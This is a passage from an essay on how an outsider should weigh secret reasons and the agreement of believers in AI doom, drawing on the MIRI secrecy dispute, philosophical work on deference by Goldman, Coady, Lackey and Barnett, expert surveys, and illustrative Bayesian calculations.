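Soares replied to the first post that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. He recalled that they had regularly miscommunicated. According to a note Taylor added, he said after the second post that he hadn't meant to say it was very likely that the tools for AGI already existed, and hadn't expected either of them to find a workable design. Other readers suggested that he had wanted a design that would fail in instructive ways. Taylor answered that such a design could not have supported the original claim, and that her reading had been reasonable given what he said.

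Nobody outside the conversation can settle what he meant. But if Soares is right, one listener had already mistaken a tentative suggestion for confident secret knowledge by the time he left the room. An outsider usually hears of secret reasons after several retellings, and can't check the wording against a text. Before giving a secret any weight, an outsider should find out how confident its holder is and which claim it supports. Even a workable recipe for AGI would mainly be evidence about when AGI will arrive, not about whether it will have goals that people can survive.

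Taylor also points out that people can demonstrate secret knowledge without revealing it. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians kept their methods secret and used them to win public contests. She writes that Soares and others at MIRI did not win bets with whatever they knew, and that the impression that they knew more was instead used to dismiss people who disagreed. The information people needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary was also secret. Military contractors work under similar rules, but legislators and inspectors with security clearance can examine at least some of their work. Taylor describes no such outside check at MIRI.

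She thinks MIRI's later admission of limited progress confirms that Soares had no workable design. That is probably right, but it doesn't refute his expectation that AGI might come soon. The researcher whose forecasts were circulating in early 2017 expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, a range that ends in 2032, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The leaders could have been right about the pace for reasons that anyone could have weighed. The partly redacted transcript of Yudkowsky's September 2021 chat with a group of anonymous guests opens with some of Soares's published reasons for thinking AGI about 85% likely by 2070. One was that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Readers may doubt that comparison, but they can assess it without any unpublished information.

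Taylor's experience also shows that secrecy can hide doubts. In 2018 Soares reported considerable disagreement about timelines within MIRI. If people who expected AGI later were discouraged from saying so in public, outsiders would have thought MIRI's researchers agreed more than they did.

### MIRI goes public

MIRI began to change course in 2023, with a TED talk and an article in *TIME* calling for a halt to AI development. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it now put policy and communication ahead of research and wanted to share its view of the situation with a broad audience. In its communications strategy, MIRI promised to be blunt and planned a short book, with a detailed online reference for the complexities the book had to omit. It also wanted to keep talking to technical readers, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

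This change makes it less likely that MIRI still has a decisive argument in reserve. In 2018 it was leaving persuasion to others, and it accepted the drawbacks of secrecy because it expected its research to go faster. Now that it wants governments to stop AI development worldwide, it has a strong reason to use its best argument. Suppose an outsider initially gave a 20% chance that MIRI held a decisive unpublished reason, and a 30% chance that such a reason would stay secret throughout a public campaign. If the campaign produces nothing decisive, the outsider's 20% should fall to about 7%.

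MIRI still keeps some things private. In a review of its communications work in 2024, MIRI wrote that some of it required discretion or careful timing. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone speaking for the institute mentioned the older policy of closed research, but said it wasn't why MIRI doesn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending. MIRI wants to be free to try several odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. These reasons concern plans and activities, and they don't suggest that the book leaves out an argument for doom.

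The most likely exception is the kind of theory that Yudkowsky refused to state in 2021. If he still thinks it would help people build AGI, he still has a reason to withhold it, however much he wants to persuade governments. Such a theory would probably bear on how suddenly AI will improve. Suppose an outsider gives a sudden jump a 30% chance, and thinks doom is 60% likely after a jump and 10% likely without one, for an overall credence of 25%. If a secret theory made them certain of the jump, their credence would rise to 60%. That is a very large change, but 60% is still far below the 95% or more that Alexander attributes to MIRI. To reach 95%, they would also need better reasons to think that AI will have fatal goals, and publishing those reasons usually wouldn't help anyone build a more powerful system.

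### Signs that a secret is worth something

People without good reasons are more likely to claim secret ones when doing so brings them respect or money, and less likely when it harms them. MIRI expected to lose donors and recruits through secrecy, which suggests that its leaders sincerely feared publication. But what harms an organisation can benefit the people in it, and Taylor thought that apparent secret knowledge brought status at MIRI. Accepting such losses is also better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy, since people make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

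Later disclosure is a better sign, provided the speaker committed to the reason beforehand. The speaker can deposit a dated copy with a third party, to be opened once the reason is no longer dangerous. Readers can then judge whether the reason was good and whether the speaker invented it afterwards. Someone whose past secret reasons turned out to be sound deserves more trust about a present one, but readers can't check this if the reasons never become safe to reveal.

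For an outsider who can't wait, the most useful sign is confirmation from an independent reviewer who has been allowed to examine the secret reason. In the table row where half of the believers without a good reason claim to have one, the claim raises the outsider's estimate from 25% to 29%. If a reviewer who approves 80% of good reasons and 10% of bad ones then examined the secret, approval would raise the estimate to 51%, and rejection would lower it to 22%.

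The reviewer of a private argument has to be someone who might have rejected it, because a colleague who already accepts the conclusion would approve too many bad reasons. In 2018 Soares mentioned the possibility of sharing findings with other closed safety groups, and he called Paul Christiano a top-tier researcher. If Christiano had seen a private argument for a sudden jump and said that it changed his mind, outsiders could have learned a good deal without seeing the argument themselves. A reviewer would also have to say roughly which premise the argument supports, or outsiders wouldn't know which belief to revise.

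### What employees of AI companies know

People at AI companies often have a different kind of private evidence, such as how an unreleased model behaves in tests and what went wrong during its training. Someone else with access to the model could repeat many of these observations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the view that work done outside the companies can seem less relevant without access to the models.

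Even people with nothing to hide may leave their evidence unpublished. Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write. The people who expect it soonest therefore have the strongest reason not to explain why, so outsiders get less evidence from the people whose reasons they would most like to see.

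An invented example shows how an employee's word compares with the evidence behind it. Suppose that a model's internal tests have a 40% chance of an alarming result if doom is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. An employee who has seen the result sounds worried 80% of the time if it is alarming and 20% of the time if it isn't, perhaps because of temperament. The employee then has a 44% chance of sounding worried if doom is coming and a 26% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 1.7, so hearing that worry raises an outsider's probability of doom from 25% to 36%.

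If the company publishes the full result and it is alarming, the ratio becomes 4 and the outsider's estimate should go to 57%. If the published result is not alarming, the estimate should fall to 18%, even though the employee was worried. In both cases the employee's worry adds nothing to the published result, as Yudkowsky's equation requires, because it was evidence only of what the test had found.

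The shift is complete only if the company publishes everything that influenced the employee. A company may describe a test in general terms, leave out the runs that went badly or report an accident months after it happened. If an employee who has seen the full record is still worried after reading the company's account, an outsider has reason to suspect that something is missing. Much of that suspicion goes away if an employee says publicly that the account is complete.

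Delay also makes silence less reassuring. If the company always published alarming results at once, silence would lower the outsider's estimate from 25% to 18%, exactly as a harmless result would. If half of such results were still unpublished, silence would lower it only to 22%. If the company never published them, silence would not change the estimate. An outsider who learns that a company has withheld bad news for months should therefore be less reassured by its silence from then on.

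Sceptics inside the companies have private evidence too. On the same figures, hearing from an employee who has seen the same test and isn't worried should lower the outsider's estimate from 25% to 20%. Outsiders may seldom hear from such people, because reassuring results aren't news and don't give anyone a reason to resign. But worried employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs or because they have signed confidentiality agreements, and unworried ones may be influenced by the value of their shares. It isn't obvious which group outsiders hear from too much.

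Reports of what insiders say in private don't solve this problem. MIRI wrote in 2024 that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it privately but said something weaker in public. MIRI may well be right, but people tend to stress agreement with whoever they are talking to, and those who disagree most are less likely to have the conversation. A sceptical manager at an AI company could honestly report that many colleagues privately find the fear of doom exaggerated. Outsiders would learn more if a company anonymously surveyed all the employees who had seen a particular set of results, asking for their probabilities of doom. It could then publish every answer, with as much of the results as was safe.

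## Counting believers who learned from the same sources

Many believers in AI doom learned the case for it from the same few writers, so counting believers can mislead an outsider. If a company published risk estimates from all ten of its employees, but nine had taken their view from the tenth, the ten probabilities would reflect only one person's judgement. An outsider who has decided how much weight to give one believer's conviction still has to work out how much a second or a tenth adds.

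### Goldman's guru

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the one who has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because they share his opinions, the followers are exactly as reliable as he is, but the layperson learns nothing new from their agreement. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four simply repeat what they were told.

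Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. When the guru and a follower both believe a claim, the ratio for the pair is a product:

ratio for both = ratio for the guru × P(follower agrees | guru believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(follower agrees | guru believes it, and it is false)

A slavish follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's factor in the product is 1. A follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time also adds no evidence if the percentage is the same in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. This is another case of screening off, with the guru's opinion in place of the argument.

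A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or may start from the guru's reasons, look for objections the guru never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. A layperson can often expect scientists to criticise one another in this way, but can't assume it, because two experts who have never influenced each other may both have learned from a third. Counting believers is therefore little help on its own, and Goldman would not advise anyone to side with creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary biologists.

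### Followers who might have noticed an error

The philosopher David Coady thinks Goldman's rule is false as a general principle. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he accepts that going by how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but offers a qualified defence of it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his main reply with the example of a weather forecaster. Her followers may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If several sensible people rely on her because they know her record, their reliance is evidence that the record is good.

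Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be a good judge, who believes in doom 80% of the time if it is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't, or no better than a coin toss. His belief is then 1.86 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. A follower who never examines the question, but who follows 80% of good judges and 40% of bad ones, raises this ratio to 2.33. More followers of this sort would raise it further, but never above 4, the ratio for a leader already known to be a good judge, because their support is only evidence of how reliable he is.

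Coady's reply also requires followers to judge their leader on something relevant. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, finds the reply persuasive for climate scientists, who know which of their colleagues to trust. He is much less convinced when Coady defends rumours on similar grounds, because people who share false beliefs will find a false claim plausible if it fits those beliefs. Many of Yudkowsky's readers first came to trust him through his essays about reasoning in general. Their trust is some evidence that he reasons well, but it is weaker evidence that he is right about AI than the trust of people who had watched him predict experimental results would be.

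The philosopher Jennifer Lackey replied to Goldman in 2013 by distinguishing two ways of relying on someone. An autonomous follower assesses whether the leader is reliable, checks what he says against what else the follower knows, and watches for contrary evidence. Other followers merely parrot him, as a small child accepts whatever its parents say. Lackey argues that autonomous followers add support even if their belief rests entirely on the leader's word. Parrots add none, but she thinks this is because they are irrational, not because they depend on someone else.

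Barnett answers her in *Belief Dependence* that a follower's agreement adds nothing if someone who knew the leader's opinion could have predicted it with certainty. Suppose a student, Chad, copies an answer from Beth in a logic exam. If he checks it first and would catch half of her mistakes, his agreement is informative, because he might not have agreed. A follower who accepts every true claim and rejects half the false ones would raise a leader's ratio from 4 to 8. But if Chad checks carefully and would never change anything, his agreement adds nothing. Similarly, someone who has read the whole case for doom three times may still have had no chance of rejecting it.

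On this test Goldman, Coady and Lackey are closer than they first appear, because a follower who chooses leaders well or catches their errors is not a non-discriminating reflector. In Coady's example, the follower contributes a favourable assessment of the leader, which counts only once. If Chad vetted Beth and then missed the exam through illness, the vetting would still be a reason to trust her answer. Likewise, a person who trusts Yudkowsky and repeats his views on alignment, timelines and politics has vouched for him once, so the outsider shouldn't count three separate confirmations.

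Barnett also shows that people can depend on one another in this sense without having met. In his example, millions of people determine the sex of chicks by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody can misapply. If one of them says that a chick is male, there is a 90% chance that it is, and the chance stays at 90% when the rest agree. Believers who never spoke to Yudkowsky may still have reached his conclusion by comparing AI training with human evolution, in which case a flaw in that comparison would mislead all of them.

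Some people may reject the case for doom mainly because Yudkowsky makes it. An outsider who knows this could have predicted their opinion from his, so their disagreement adds no more evidence than the agreement of someone who repeats whatever he says.

### What ten believers are worth

Most real followers are somewhere between parrots and independent judges. Suppose that one believer becomes convinced with a probability of 0.8 if doom is coming and 0.2 if it isn't, a ratio of 4. Each of nine others copies the first with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise judges alone at the same rates. Once the first believes, the chance that any one of the others does is

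if doom is coming: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95

if it is not: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80

Each of the other nine believers therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.19. Together the nine multiply it by 4.7, which raises it from 4 to about 19. If the believers were independent, two would have a ratio of 16, and ten would have a ratio of about a million.

| How often the other nine copy | What each of them adds | Ratio for all ten | Outsider's credence, starting from 10% |
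|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | about 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |
| 50% of the time | 1.5 | 154 | 94% |
| 75% of the time | 1.19 | 19 | 68% |
| 90% of the time | 1.07 | 7 | 44% |
| Always | 1 | 4 | 31% |

The top row is unrealistic even for people who never copy, because it requires each of them to have separate evidence about doom. Ten people who all judge the same argument can't supply more evidence than that argument contains. The table also assumes that the outsider knows how often the nine copy, but most outsiders can only guess.

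Dissent works differently, because if one of the nine is unconvinced, that person must have judged alone. A copier would have agreed. The dissent has a probability of 0.05 if doom is coming and 0.20 if it isn't, so it divides the odds on doom by 4, as an independent sceptic's would, and cancels the agreement of about eight of the others. An outsider assessing a close-knit group should therefore pay most attention to members who broke with it. Ngo's doubts about Yudkowsky's confidence deserve extra weight for this reason.

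### Deference in MIRI's circle

Nobody has measured how often people around MIRI copy one another, but some of them have described it. In his November 2025 post *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen recalls how he used to explain why he worked on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. He would say that understanding it better would reveal what kinds of agent are possible and, eventually, how to set an AI's values. He believed this, but he now wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that" before any longer explanation.

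He thinks this kind of deference caused a mistake across the whole field. People working to reduce the risk put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI, partly because Yudkowsky had started with research. He sees similar deference in the belief that AGI will arrive within a decade. He thinks that belief is somewhat overconfident and less widely held than it seems, because many people who state it are repeating others.

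His remedy is for people to say when they are deferring. If they attribute an opinion to a particular person, listeners can check whether that person really holds it and criticise the reasons. In the example of ten believers, the outsider could then count separate judgements instead of guessing about the group. If all nine others said they had copied, the ratio would fall from 19 to 4 and the outsider's credence from 68% to 31%. If seven said they had copied and two said they had judged alone, the ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and the credence would rise to 88%.

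Benson-Tilsen had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject. Wei Dai, who has disagreed with Yudkowsky's strategy for many years, objected in the comments that people should never have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy. He listed errors that he thinks were obvious at the time, such as believing that a small team could build a safe superintelligence before anyone else and focusing too much on one kind of AI risk. He also blamed Yudkowsky for writing very confidently and not discouraging people from deferring to him. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions, and that people wrongly took this as a sign that he was good at choosing strategies.

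Benson-Tilsen answered that some deference is unavoidable because nobody can become an expert on every important question, and that in his post he was mostly complaining about the effects of deference. Wei Dai later accepted that he had partly misunderstood the post. He still thought the example was poor, because people who were going to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the strategic questions themselves. He asked whether they had deferred because of their age, because an organisation Yudkowsky had founded was paying them, or because deferring is human nature. Benson-Tilsen replied that being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer.

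Both men may be right. If people had labelled their deference, outsiders would have seen how few had examined the strategy, and more independent study might have produced a better one. Today an outsider can ask only for the labelling.

In the post, Benson-Tilsen describes deferring about what to work on and suspects that others defer about when AGI will arrive. This doesn't show that believers copied their opinion about doom, since someone can judge the danger independently and still accept a colleague's choice of research topic. But Benson-Tilsen calls himself exceptionally unwilling to defer, and if even he took his research topic from Yudkowsky, others in the circle may have deferred to Yudkowsky more. The pressure to defer that Taylor described also makes copying more likely. An outsider has good reason to count the agreement of MIRI's staff as a few independent judgements at most.

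### Who joins the field

People who find the case for doom convincing are much more likely than others to take up work on AI risk. An outsider should therefore expect a high share of believers among those workers whether or not the case is good, even if each of them formed their view independently.

Most people who work on AI risk could believe in doom whether or not it is coming, because those who find the case convincing are more likely to join the field. For example, say 1,000 capable people read the case, and it convinces 300 of them if doom is coming and 100 if it isn't. One in five of the convinced goes to work on AI risk, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. The field will then have 67 members if doom is coming, of whom 60 (90%) are believers, and 29 members if it isn't, of whom 20 (69%) are believers.

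If an outsider learned that a reader picked at random from the 1,000 was convinced, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and the outsider's credence would rise from 10% to 25%. Learning the same about a random member of the field has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which would raise it to 13%. The missing evidence is the opinions of the readers who were unconvinced and went back to other work. Outsiders rarely hear from them because they seldom write reviews or answer surveys of AI safety researchers.

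A researcher at MIRI who comes to think the risk is 5% has less reason to stay. If that researcher leaves, the remaining staff agree more than before, although nobody has learned anything. An outsider who counts only current employees will miss the dissenters whose opinions are the most informative. Former employees are therefore worth finding, though some will have left over quarrels or pay rather than because they changed their minds.

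Selection also skews opinion on the other side. People who take the danger very seriously are less likely to spend a career making AI more capable, so the people who choose that career will tend to be less worried than the average person who has considered the question. Outsiders who discount safety researchers' opinions because of selection should also discount the confidence of engineers at AI companies.

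### Statements, surveys and prominent names

As believers often point out, concern about extinction now extends well beyond MIRI's circle, to people who depend much less on Yudkowsky. But most of these people endorse a weaker claim than his.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% could sign it as readily as someone who thinks it is 98%, so the signatures hardly help an outsider choose between those figures. The three company heads are trying to build very powerful AI, and they presumably did not mean that success would almost certainly kill them. The signatures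 are also only partly independent, since the signatories endorsed a text that someone else had written, and later ones could see who had already signed. The list is still good evidence that many informed people think the danger is real.

Surveys give a better count because respondents choose their own figures without seeing anyone else's. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer to its questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The odds at MIRI's 95% are 361 times the odds at 5%. Believers can cite the survey against anyone who calls the risk negligible, but not as support for near-certainty.

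The respondents may not have formed their opinions independently, since many had presumably read the same news reports about the same few researchers. Only about 15% of those whom AI Impacts contacted replied, and people who worry about AI might be more willing to answer, or less. Some respondents, like the experts in Field's survey, may hardly have known the arguments. An outsider should therefore treat the result as the opinion of a large profession that has mostly thought about other things, rather than as 2,778 independent assessments of the case for doom.

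Hinton and Bengio provide some of the best individual evidence. Both helped develop the methods behind current AI, so they were well placed to notice technical mistakes. Both became publicly alarmed around 2023, years after Yudkowsky began publishing his arguments. Nobody could have predicted their agreement from his opinion, since they had known the field for decades without sharing his alarm. They are not fully independent of each other, because they are old colleagues reacting to the same advances. Hinton has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, which is alarming but leaves extinction far from certain.

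In September 2026 the two men and other researchers published a joint paper. Co-authors discuss and revise a text until all of them can accept it, so their agreement on its wording is almost guaranteed. Many names on one paper are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of separate papers would be. An outsider should judge the paper's argument directly, and ask the co-authors for their own probabilities before treating them as supporters of any particular figure.

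Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, dismisses the fear of extinction. An outsider who considers the three men equally reliable and independent, and gives each a ratio of 4, ends up with 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4, because two take the risk seriously and one doesn't. This ratio applies to the claim that the risk is serious, not to near-certain doom, which none of the three has endorsed. LeCun didn't copy his view from anyone, but his years leading AI research at Meta gave him an interest in the technology's reputation. His scepticism also rests partly on doubt that language models can reach human-level intelligence. Even if they can't, the argument in the 2025 book could still apply to any system that does.

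Learning that an expert is less worried can be a reason for an outsider to worry more. Suppose that both started with a 5% probability of doom, and that separate evidence then raised the outsider's estimate to 25% and the expert's to 20%. The expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75, so combining it with the outsider's own would give 61%. In practice, the two have usually seen much of the same evidence, which the outsider should count only once. If all their evidence is the same, the expert's lower estimate suggests that the outsider has slightly overestimated its strength.

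### Questions to ask a believer

An outsider can learn a lot about whether a believer's or sceptic's opinion is independent by asking them a few questions or looking for the answers in their writing.

- What did you think before you knew what Yudkowsky thought, and what changed your mind? Someone whose worry began with their own experiments has a separate route to the conclusion. Someone who was persuaded by his essays may still have checked them, so the next question matters more for that person.
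- Which of his arguments have you rejected? A believer who has thrown out one argument and kept another has shown that agreement was not automatic. Christiano did this with the 2022 list.
- What probability would you give if you set other people's opinions aside? Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, compares this with asking a doctor for a second opinion. The doctor may privately give weight to the first diagnosis, but the patient needs to know what she concludes from the symptoms and test results alone. He argues that agreement among experts who report in this way is a more reliable guide to the truth, even though it may be reasonable for each of them to take account of the others in private.
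- Is that figure an average of other people's? Barnett describes someone who asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, but she adds nothing for a person who already knows what the three said. A writer who sets a probability of doom by averaging respected forecasters is in the same position.
- Would I be hearing from you if you had decided the other way? A MIRI employee who lost faith in the case would probably have changed jobs. A machine-learning professor who looked into the question out of curiosity would have the same job whatever the answer, and might have published it either way.
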